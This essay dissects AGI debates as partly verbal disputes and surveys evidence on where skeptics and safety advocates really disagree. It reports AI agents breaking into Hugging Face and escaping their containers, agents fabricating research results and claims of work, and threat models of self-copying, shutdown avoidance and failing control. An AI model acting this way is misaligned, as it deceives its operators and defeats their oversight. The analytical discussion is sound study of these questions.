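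Some critics do say both that AI works badly and that it is dangerous. Their best defense is that a bad product can do a great deal of harm if powerful people buy it. Suppose a company pays ten people a total of $500,000 a year to handle 1,000 complaints, and they resolve 900. It replaces them with a program that costs $50,000 a year and resolves 600. The company saves $450,000, but ten people lose their jobs and 300 more customers get no help. The company can gain from a worse program because other people bear the failures.

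The computer scientist Cal Newport gives a similar reply about the Hugging Face attack. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he thinks that the companies' commitment to futurist ideas drives much of their irresponsible behavior, more than commercial motives do. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if they carry on as they are, and considers the harm entirely avoidable.

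The reply works for harms that depend on misplaced trust, such as a bad benefits decision or a wrong diagnosis, because people can prevent them by refusing to rely on the machine. It works less well for Newport's own example, because Hugging Face had not relied on OpenAI's agents for anything. The agents got in because they were good at hacking. Calling superintelligence a fairy tale doesn't settle whether better agents could go beyond mayhem, because that depends on what they will be able to do.

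## Testing whether the dispute is about words

People who argue about AGI might agree on every fact about the machines and differ only over what to call them. The philosopher David Chalmers gives a test for this in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). He applies it to old philosophical arguments, such as the one about free will, but it also works on arguments about AGI. The result depends a good deal on who is arguing.

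### The squirrel and the method of elimination

Chalmers starts with a story that William James told in 1907. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. James said that whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. If it means passing from the north of the squirrel to the east, the south and the west, he does. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, then behind it, then on its left, he doesn't, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. People who disagree about the answer have nothing left to argue about once they distinguish the two meanings.

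In a verbal dispute, as Chalmers uses the phrase, people disagree about a sentence wholly because they disagree about what a word in it means. If they also disagree about something else, the dispute is partly verbal. *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, a set of slides by Chalmers, contrasts a verbal dispute with a factual one. People who agree on the meaning of "planet" will agree on whether Pluto is one, but people who agree on the meaning of "killed" can still disagree about whether Oswald killed Kennedy.

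The same sentence can cause a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual one between another. If one person thinks the animal on the trunk was a mouse, the argument over whether the man went round a squirrel is about the animal. A dispute can be verbal even when one person is wrong about what the words mean. Suppose everyone else uses "go round" in only one of James's senses, and one of the two people has misunderstood the phrase. Correcting the mistake would end the argument without teaching either of them anything about the squirrel.

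People can also agree only in words. Two investors may both call a company "successful" when one means that it makes money and the other that it is famous.

Asking people to define their terms is one way to expose all this, but most of us can't define most of the words we use. Chalmers therefore recommends the method of elimination, which requires no definitions:

1. Bar the disputed word, along with any undisputed synonyms.
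2. Look for a sentence without the word that the two people still disagree about and that is part of their original dispute. Roughly, it is part of the dispute if settling it either way would bring them to agree on the original sentence, and would do so without just changing their minds about what the word means.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is not wholly verbal, and they can argue about that sentence instead. If there is none, the dispute is wholly verbal, apart from some unusual cases discussed below.

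Chalmers has a variant for questions of the form "What is X?", which he calls the subscript gambit. Suppose one person says that freedom is the ability to do what you want, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of your choices. They label these freedom₁ and freedom₂ and stop using "freedom" on its own. If they still disagree, perhaps about whether anyone without freedom₂ deserves blame, that is their real argument. If they agree that freedom₁ brings a modest kind of responsibility and that freedom₂ would be worth having, their dispute was only about the word.

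Someone may still ask which of the two is *really* freedom. Chalmers replies that this is a question about how people use a word, or about the concept in their heads. He says linguists and psychologists can study it, but nothing else depends on the answer.

### LeCun and the people who call humans general

Yann LeCun and his co-authors argue that human intelligence is not general, and Demis Hassabis answered that "general" need not mean "universal". Applying the test means restating their disagreement without the words "general", "universal" or "AGI".

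- LeCun's side can still say that a brain solves only a tiny fraction of the problems a computer could pose, that the best human chess player loses to ordinary programs, and that people can nevertheless learn a wide range of impressive things.
- Hassabis's side can say that a person can learn an enormous variety of tasks, though no one has the time or memory to learn them all.

The two statements don't contradict each other, and LeCun's paper includes most of what is in Hassabis's statement. The dispute over whether humans are general is entirely about words.

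LeCun's paper also recommends that researchers build specialized systems, or a system that sends each job to a specialized part, rather than one system that treats all jobs alike. Hassabis may well disagree, and experiments could show who is right. This disagreement about what to build is separate from the dispute about whether humans are general. Even if LeCun came to believe that a single broad system does every job best, he would still deny that brains are general, because he thinks they solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems. It belongs instead to the dispute over whether AGI is a sensible goal, so that dispute is only partly verbal.

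LeCun's disagreement with Blaise Agüera y Arcas gives a different result. Agüera y Arcas says that the first large language models were already general because, he told Musser, predicting the next word in a text takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that has mastered it can go on to do much else. Some people who lose the ability to speak after brain damage can still do mathematics or compose music, but he says language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning.

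If neither could use the word "general", Agüera y Arcas would say that a program trained to predict text learns so much about the world that people can ask it to do an open-ended range of things. LeCun would say that such a program doesn't learn to predict what its own actions would do in the physical world, and that more of the same training won't help.

They could both be right if Agüera y Arcas has only written requests in mind. But they seem to disagree about how much a machine can learn about the world from text, which can be tested. One could ask a model trained only on text to predict what happens when somebody stacks unfamiliar objects in a certain order, then stack them to check the prediction. So this dispute is partly verbal, although it involves the same word and one of the same people.

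### Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI?

The argument in September 2026 should have been easy to settle, because it was about a single product. Some people said yes and others said no, but that was the only sense in which it had two sides.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said after the release of GPT-6 Astra that "AGI has arrived." Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who had already welcomed reporters to the AGI era, said in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

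Chalmers notes that his method is also useful for a claim made by one person. Removing "AGI" from Huang's sentence leaves nothing to check, but more of Brockman's claim remains. According to an account of the launch quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that future observers might see Astra as the model that marked its arrival. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads this as a claim about history. The first smartphone lacked most of what phones do today, but it began the smartphone era. Without the word "AGI", Brockman's claim might be that people will look back on 2026 as the time when machines started doing much of what only people could do before. A critic can deny that, though neither of them will be able to prove their case for years.

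The people who answered the question with reasons are easier to restate.

| | Is Astra an AGI? | The same opinion without the word |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | Yes, and so were models several years ago | People can ask it to do an open-ended range of things |
| Joscha Bach, an AGI pioneer | No | It needed vast amounts of text and computing power, and a better system would be far more compact and learn much more from much less |
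| Ben Goertzel | No | It does nothing that Goertzel couldn't do himself, only faster, and it has no creative spark |
| Gary Marcus | Unproven, at the least | The thing to find out is whether it can do eight out of ten very different tasks |

In his answer to Huang, Marcus referred to a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They said success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

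The dispute between Agüera y Arcas and Bach looks entirely about words. Nobody denies that people can ask Astra for almost anything, or that OpenAI used an enormous amount of text to train it. They differ over which of these facts should decide the label.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 don't address Bach's complaint. In this test, the latest of François Chollet's, a system has to work out an unfamiliar game without written instructions. According to AGI Society, Astra used fewer actions than the test's median human baseline on 96 percent of levels. That suggests it learns very efficiently once it is in a new game, but Bach is complaining about everything it consumed before it saw the game. Anybody arguing about this should bar "learns efficiently" as well, since the phrase can refer to either.

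Even the name "Astra" is ambiguous. On the same test, it scored 62.7 percent with standard software and 99.9 percent with software that let it keep its reasoning between requests. OpenAI says its Navier–Stokes proof came from a more capable internal model and that Astra formalized and verified it. Someone who says that OpenAI's machines have made a great discovery and someone who says that Astra has no creative spark may therefore both be right.

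Goertzel's complaint is the one most about facts rather than words. "Creative spark" is hardly clearer than "AGI", but he could restate the complaint as a prediction, for example that Astra will not produce an important idea that specialists in some field had missed. An admirer of Astra would predict the opposite. His other remark, that Astra does nothing he couldn't do, sets a high bar, because he has researched AI for decades. A program that could do whatever Goertzel can, only faster, would look very general to most employers.

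The definition in OpenAI's charter raises another factual question, whether Astra outperforms people at most paid work. Bauschard sees no public evidence that it does. The scores OpenAI reports are uneven, and none of them measures paid work. Astra got 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath collection of advanced mathematics problems, 72.6 percent on a test of using a desktop computer, and 57.9 percent on a test of command-line tasks.

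So the dispute over Astra is mostly about words. Most of what each participant told the press about Astra is compatible with what the others said. The rest of the dispute is over two fairly specific questions, one about original ideas and one about paid work, which they could argue about without mentioning AGI.

Some of the agreement was only verbal too. Agüera y Arcas and Huang would both accept the sentence "AGI has arrived", but Agüera y Arcas thinks it arrived years ago with the first large language models, and Huang was presumably celebrating something else. Bach and Goertzel both say that Astra doesn't qualify as AGI, but a small, quick-learning system with no original ideas might meet Bach's standard and would still fail Goertzel's.

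Bauschard, who writes about education, mostly wants schools to stop waiting for agreement on whether a system counts as AGI. He argues that a system can make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete before it meets every philosopher's definition. This is the method of elimination in practice, since a head teacher needs to know whether the software can write a pupil's essay and doesn't need the term "AGI".

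### Bender and Hanna against a safety advocate

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna think "AGI" is mainly a way to sell things, while safety advocates use the word freely, so this might look like the most verbal of the disputes. To test that, both sides would have to argue without the words "AGI", "AI", "intelligence" and "understanding", and call the systems programs. Barring "AGI" alone isn't enough, because Bender also objects to "artificial intelligence", and her best-known argument is about whether language models understand anything.

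Bender and Hanna's position is then roughly as follows. Companies take programs that predict text and sell them as able to do socially important work. The programs write fluently without any connection to what the words refer to, so they do the work badly. Employers and governments buy them anyway, and workers and the public are harmed as a result. Bender and Hanna see no reason to expect such programs to act on their own or become very powerful.

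The safety advocate would say that companies are building programs that can carry out long plans, in fields such as computer security, about as well as skilled people. Some of these programs do things that nobody wanted. If companies keep making them more capable without a reliable way to stop them, the programs could kill a great many people.

Both statements keep almost all of their content. The two sides still disagree about what programs will be able to do and whether they will do it without a person directing each step, and answering those questions would do much to resolve the dispute. The dispute about the danger is therefore not verbal.

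The subscript gambit does help with the argument over whether the programs *understand*. Bender and Koller used the word to mean working out what the speaker intends, which we can call understanding₁. Understanding₂ is the ability to handle requests correctly, including new ones. A safety advocate who says that a program understands computer networks nearly always means understanding₂. Bender denies that text alone can give a program understanding₁, so each could accept the other's claim.

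Granting it would weaken Bender's argument, though. She and Koller suggested that a program might translate accurately without understanding. If a program can translate without understanding₁, it may also be able to break into a bank without it, so the lack of understanding₁ is no reassurance. To conclude that a program won't be powerful because it doesn't understand, Bender must also claim that programs without understanding₁ will fail at the tasks that matter. The story of the octopus and the bear was meant to support that claim. It is a claim of fact, and the attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI agents in July 2026 is evidence against at least some versions of it.

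### Where the word itself matters

Chalmers thinks verbal disputes sometimes matter. The disputed word may appear in a law or a contract, or it may be a word like "torture" or "terrorism", which changes people's attitude to whatever it covers. In these cases a dispute can be verbal without being *merely* verbal. He imagines a prize that pays out only if a philosophical doctrine turns out to have one meaning and not another. Money would then depend on the answer, but people would still have to find it by studying how the word is used.

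OpenAI and Microsoft wrote a very similar prize into their contract. In 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Futurism, Sam Altman believed OpenAI was close to being able to declare it had reached AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was skeptical. Both men may have been sincere, but Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's later technology were at stake, and each man's opinion suited his company.

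OpenAI (2025) announced new terms that October. They added the independent panel that would have to verify any declaration of AGI, but reduced how much depended on its answer. The terms that OpenAI and Microsoft announced together in April 2026 left nothing depending on that answer.

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
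| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | None on the license, and OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud provider |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

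The October version lasted six months. On February 27, 2026, the two companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved had not changed, in a statement quoted in Willison's history of the clause. Two months later, the payments no longer depended on AGI.

When reporters asked Brockman in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI now had nothing to lose by using it. That seems right about the incentives. Under the October terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, and the panel's agreement would have ended OpenAI's payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights. By September, a declaration no longer had those consequences.

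A panel like that would have had to determine what the companies had agreed to call AGI, not what AGI really is. The reported profit test of about $100 billion makes more sense as a contractual definition than as an account of intelligence, since accountants can add up profits. Elsewhere in the October terms, the companies avoided having to define AGI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI itself before anyone had declared it, the models would be subject to limits on computing power, which engineers can measure.

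Investors have also had to deal with the word. In February 2026, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that Amazon would invest $15 billion in OpenAI at once, and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock-market listing. The companies were still negotiating. After they signed, GeekWire found in the filings that two events could force Amazon to pay the $35 billion, a stock-market listing or a "Mandatory Funding Event", and that the companies had blacked out the definition of the second.

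The Verge and others guessed that the hidden event was AGI. GeekWire thought that Altman had signaled otherwise when he told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". But his remark doesn't settle the question, because a deal in which AGI triggers a payment doesn't stop at AGI. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* cites a July 31 Financial Times report that Amazon had completed the full $50 billion. That doesn't settle it either, because the filings allowed Amazon to buy the remaining shares whenever it liked. If the milestone was AGI, the public doesn't know which definition the two companies agreed would trigger the $35 billion payment.

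Laws raise the same difficulty, but they cannot be kept secret. Chalmers mentions "marriage" and "murder", where deciding what the word covers can change somebody's life. If a statute banned "AGI" or "superintelligence", as some campaigners want, a court would have to decide which programs it covered. Its drafters would have to define the word, and that definition would determine what was banned. They could equally well leave the word out and list the abilities that worried them.

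### Arguing about what a word should mean

Most people in the Astra dispute were arguing about how people *ought* to use "AGI", not how English speakers do use it, which is a question for a survey. Chalmers thinks questions about how people ought to use a word are real ones, and he calls them "the ethics of terminology", a name he borrows from the philosopher Charles Peirce.

The accepted meaning of an important word affects which questions come up easily and which conclusions people jump to, though perfectly rational beings might not care which label goes with which idea. Chalmers cites Sally Haslanger's argument that words such as "race" and "gender" do a practical job and ought to have whatever meanings do it best. He says much the same about the astronomers who argued over Pluto. They knew what Pluto was like but disagreed about whether a definition of "planet" that included it would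 serve science and the public better than one that did not. Some words also carry prestige. Chalmers notes that philosophers are drawn to study whatever is called "meaning", so it matters which of several phenomena gets the name.

The label "AGI" is an honor that attracts money and researchers. Suppose two officials agree about all of Astra's test results. One wants newspapers to call it AGI because governments would then take the technology seriously. The other objects because people would then trust the program with work it does badly, as Eryk Salvaggio fears. Their factual disagreement is about how the public would react, not about Astra, and researchers could test it by showing people headlines with and without the label and asking what they would let the program do.

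This also explains some behavior that otherwise looks confused. Musser describes how researchers used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after each advance, so that chess stopped counting as a sign of intelligence once computers had mastered it. The leading companies are now trying to erase that boundary. Both groups are recommending a way of speaking rather than reporting a discovery, and "Welcome to the AGI era" reads better as such a recommendation than as a measurement.

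Chalmers objects to presenting a proposal about how to use a word as if it were a fact. "We should call Astra an AGI" prompts people to ask why, and the answer may be that the label would help to raise money. "Astra is an AGI" makes the same proposal sound like something OpenAI discovered through research.

### The limits of the test

The method is a rule of thumb. After barring a word, someone still has to judge whether the dispute over the new sentence is also verbal, and the only way to check is to bar more words and try again. "Creative", "efficient" and "powerful" all needed this treatment above, and a determined opponent could ask for it with "task" and "harm".

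The test can also find a real disagreement where the original dispute was only about a word. Suppose Jo uses "AGI" for a program that can do office work if someone checks it, and Mo uses it for one that can do office work unsupervised. They agree that Astra can do the work only if someone checks it, so their dispute over whether Astra is an AGI is wholly verbal. Suppose they also disagree about how often Astra makes mistakes. Jo, who thinks mistakes are rare, would stop calling it an AGI if they proved to be common, and Mo would start if they proved to be rare. If they agreed about the mistakes, they would therefore agree about whether Astra is an AGI, so the test would count the mistakes as part of the dispute. Chalmers admits that this can happen but isn't much troubled by it, since Jo and Mo have at least found something worth arguing about.

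A more practical weakness is that the test works best when the people in the dispute can answer questions. Huang has not said what he would claim without the word "AGI". If he means that Astra can already do the jobs of most office workers, his dispute with Marcus is mostly about facts, and the verdict on the whole Astra affair would have to shift toward a factual dispute.

In unusual cases, barring a word leaves only synonyms. Two people may agree on everything a mouse does and everything that happens in its brain, and still disagree about whether it is conscious. If they can't say "conscious", they will say "has experiences", and if they can't say that either, they will soon run out of words. Chalmers thinks they still have a real disagreement, and he calls ideas like consciousness "bedrock". Others, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, have held that no question remains once we know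 what the mouse's brain does. The test can't decide whether these disputes are verbal, because that is what the two camps disagree about.

Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean something like whether the machine has a soul or is conscious. The test will not help them much, but it will at least separate their question from the one about office work. A person who denies that any program could be conscious can still believe that a program could shut down a power grid.

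Chalmers puts the moral "ought" in the same class. Bender and Hanna could agree with a safety advocate on every prediction about what programs will do and still disagree about whether people ought to give priority to the workers programs are hurting now or to the larger number of people programs might kill later. Rewording the question would not settle that disagreement.

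## What the two sides still disagree about

Skeptics and safety advocates disagree about a lot even without the word "AGI", but they have to find out which of their differences matter. Three projects have tried to help. One had opponents argue for eight weeks, another had opponents write an essay together, and the third was a survey.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined this as extinction, or a collapse so deep that, for example, the world's population would stay below a million for a million years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

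Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters and the other two were subject experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all subject experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and others in the Effective Altruism movement recommended them. Both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

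| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several severe outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
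| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Three of the six people in the concerned group who lowered their forecasts credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4, so the group's drop from 25 to 20 percent is weak evidence of a concession. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

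The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would be settled by about 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

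One of their examples helps explain why the effect is so small. A skeptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent and the chance of a certain discovery at 20 percent. If the discovery is made, the skeptic's estimate of the risk more than triples to 3.37 percent, which is still far below 20 percent. If it isn't, the estimate falls to 0.41 percent.

The groups also wanted different evidence. The most informative questions for the concerned participants were mostly about progress in alignment research, while those for the skeptics were mostly about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. For each group, another very informative question was whether its own peers would change their minds.

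Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100, so these skeptics were not disputing the timeline, at least for this century. Both also gave similar chances of a severe outcome over a thousand years, meaning extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low average well-being. They disagreed mainly about how soon AI would far exceed people at everything relevant, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

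These disagreements came from different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants noted that when humans arrived on most continents, the large mammals there died out, and they expected AI more intelligent than humans to be just as bad for us. Nothing that happens before 2030 is likely to show which view is right.

Opponents who work together seldom convert each other on any subject. When *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars about such projects, about 34 percent reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent said it was complicated. The 2023 project is good evidence that its participants' disagreement did not come from ignorance of each other's arguments, but it is no evidence about who was right. Because the organizers picked people who disagreed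 strongly, the medians don't represent forecasters or AI researchers in general.

### A joint essay

"AI as Normal Technology" and *AI 2027* both appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, describes a scenario in which AI matches people at virtually everything within a few years and then quickly surpasses them. That July, members of both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), an essay in the magazine Asterisk, then set out eleven points on which the two teams agreed.

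Five of the points are forecasts. The first is that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply. The second is that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. The third is that models will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks. The fourth is that in 2029 models may still fail at chores such as booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived. The fifth is that AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

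The other six concern policy:

- Alignment is an unsolved problem.
- Nobody should give today's AI autonomous control of critical systems.
- Developers should be open about their safety measures and accept independent audits.
- Governments need experts who can follow the industry.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
- A secret, rapid acceleration of AI research would be dangerous.

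The two teams still disagreed about how far good benchmark scores translate into useful work. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They thought strong AGI could not come out of a laboratory because building it would require long experience in the real world. The *AI 2027* team expected automated AI research to produce it much sooner, and three members gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. The team expected other methods of control to fail as systems became increasingly superhuman, so it considered alignment essential.

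Both teams expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, and they were probably wrong. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem ten months after the Asterisk essay appeared. One can argue that mathematics is a special case because a computer can check the proof, but the essay made no such exception. Agreement among a few opponents willing to sign a joint statement is weak evidence that the statement is true.

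### A survey of experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed more people but took much less of each person's time. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, a higher bar than most definitions set.

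| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
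| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of belief. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think it will have no goals of its own, people can always switch it off, and its dangers are overstated. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to think advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves and researchers should worry about catastrophe.

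The division is less sharp than the word "clusters" suggests. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and a correlation of 0.25 means that one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Since 77 percent of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated, at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

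Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Sixty-three percent of respondents knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's coffee-fetching robot. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The skeptics of 2023 spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, and their estimates of the risk stayed near 0.1 percent. Reading a short passage about AI also had no clear effect on the opinions of Field's respondents.

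The skeptics in all three projects were mostly forecasters or computer scientists, so the results are a poor guide to what Bender, Gebru and other AI-ethics critics would say. One of Field's respondents wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", but none of the nine statements covered that risk.

### Checkable and open-ended work

The two sides still disagree about four questions that can be stated without the word "AGI." The best studied is whether success at tasks that software can check carries over to tasks that software can't check.

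In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credits for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

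The agents did all the engineering without help. They proposed lines of research close to those the authors had chosen, but dropped them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. AI reviewers that the agents consulted rejected every draft and spotted many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. On one of the two questions, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

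Two other tests had similar results. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers on directions from scientists at American national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the published technique's gains.

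Xuan (2026), in *REE*, seems to find the opposite. Claude Opus 5.5 beat an established expert solution on 86 percent of 100 "open-ended" research problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81 percent. But "open-ended", like "AGI", can mean different things. In Xuan's test, an agent starts with a working solution and has up to 12 hours to raise its score. In the NeurIPS experiment, there was no score to raise, and the agent had to decide what would count as an answer. Both results can be right, and together they suggest that agents are very good at improving something once somebody has decided how to measure it.

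AI agents' success depends on more than whether software can check their work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents complete 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models), although engineers can presumably test that code.

The NeurIPS experiment covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers admit that they are known for one side of this debate and say they would like opponents on the team next time. They also leave open whether companies could speed up progress without AI doing this kind of research.

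Skeptics should change their minds if agents answer several dozen unpublished questions and reviewers who don't know who wrote each paper rate the agents' papers as highly as the researchers' own. The test would have to count every attempt. In May 2026 Google announced that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google released neither the prompt nor the code.

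Safety advocates should worry less about AI taking over AI research if models' results on open-ended tasks stay flat for several generations while their scores on checkable tasks keep rising.

### Acting against their operators

In Welleck's test, 114 of the 135 papers also failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its records. This supports both sides, because an agent that invents results is a poor scientist, as skeptics would expect, and has also misled the person who gave it the job.

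After the break-ins of 2026, it is hard to deny that AI agents sometimes do serious things their operators don't want. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer involved in several lawsuits against AI companies, complains in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that the media's predictions of catastrophe come from science fiction, which he calls the "Skynet fallacy". But he accepts that AI systems are already hacking their way out of their containers. The argument is now about how far this could go. The Asterisk essay sets out a shared view that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and a disagreement about whether outside controls will still hold when the systems are much stronger.

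Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face stopped when their runs ended, which is far from the resistance to shutdown that the project's participants had in mind in 2023. The skeptics in that project said that theory didn't persuade them but a demonstration would. A system in ordinary use, with its safeguards on, should be enough if it kept pursuing, from one day to the next, an aim nobody had given it and acted to keep people from stopping it.

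The concerned participants also said in advance what would reassure them. If evaluators had still not found such abilities by 2030, after years of further progress, they would worry less. They should also worry less if serious misconduct became rarer as models became more capable, provided that outside investigators had full access and the models couldn't tell they were under test. It takes a long record to show that something is rare, so this evidence will take longer to collect than evidence that something bad is possible, which a single incident can provide.

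### Whether institutions can adapt in time

In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their argument about jobs but not the one about danger. Thompson had noted that American growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent, as one would expect if AI were spreading slowly. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, grants that slow adoption does not protect anyone from attackers. Safety depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how much society has invested in resilience.

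Some skeptics would rather make society resilient to misuse than try to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons worked to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent, and rivals can match the leading models within months. Defenses therefore need to improve quickly. For example, if rivals catch up in nine months and hospitals need three years to secure their computers, the hospitals will be exposed for 27 months.

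Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience, and say that slow policymaking makes drastic measures look attractive. Resilience, their remedy, therefore depends on institutions they describe as sclerotic. A safety advocate will see that as a reason to delay the models. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that harsh restrictions have serious drawbacks and are easy to get around, although they see some merit in testing models before release if it gives defenders a head start.

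The evidence so far is mixed. The three participants who became less worried in 2023 did so because governments and the public had started to pay attention, but attention doesn't guarantee a working defense. Researchers could measure how long each dangerous ability takes to spread from the leading models to widely available ones, and how long defenders take to prepare for it. Safety advocates should worry less about releasing models if defenders regularly finish first, while Narayanan and Kapoor should accept more limits on release if the ability regularly spreads first.

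### Who must prove what, and which harms come first

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that restricting a technology because of harm that hasn't happened yet requires an especially good justification, above all when a milder measure would work. Many safety advocates think that developers should first have to show that a system is safe. Gebru and Torres, two of the industry's harshest critics, are closer to the safety advocates than to Narayanan and Kapoor on this question, because they want engineers to build systems that they can test for a defined purpose.

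Better forecasts would not necessarily settle the disagreement. One of the skeptics in the 2023 project wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity and a 25 percent chance, because both were "too damn high". Even the skeptics' median of 0.12 percent, multiplied by eight billion people, comes to about ten million expected deaths. Some people will find that figure alarming, while others will reject the calculation because they think nobody knows the probability well enough for the result to mean anything.

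The relevant evidence is how often warnings of this kind come true. If AI repeatedly causes harms that researchers had predicted from theory, skeptics should accept weaker evidence for the next warning. If the predicted harms keep failing to appear, even where nobody took precautions, advocates should expect to need stronger evidence.

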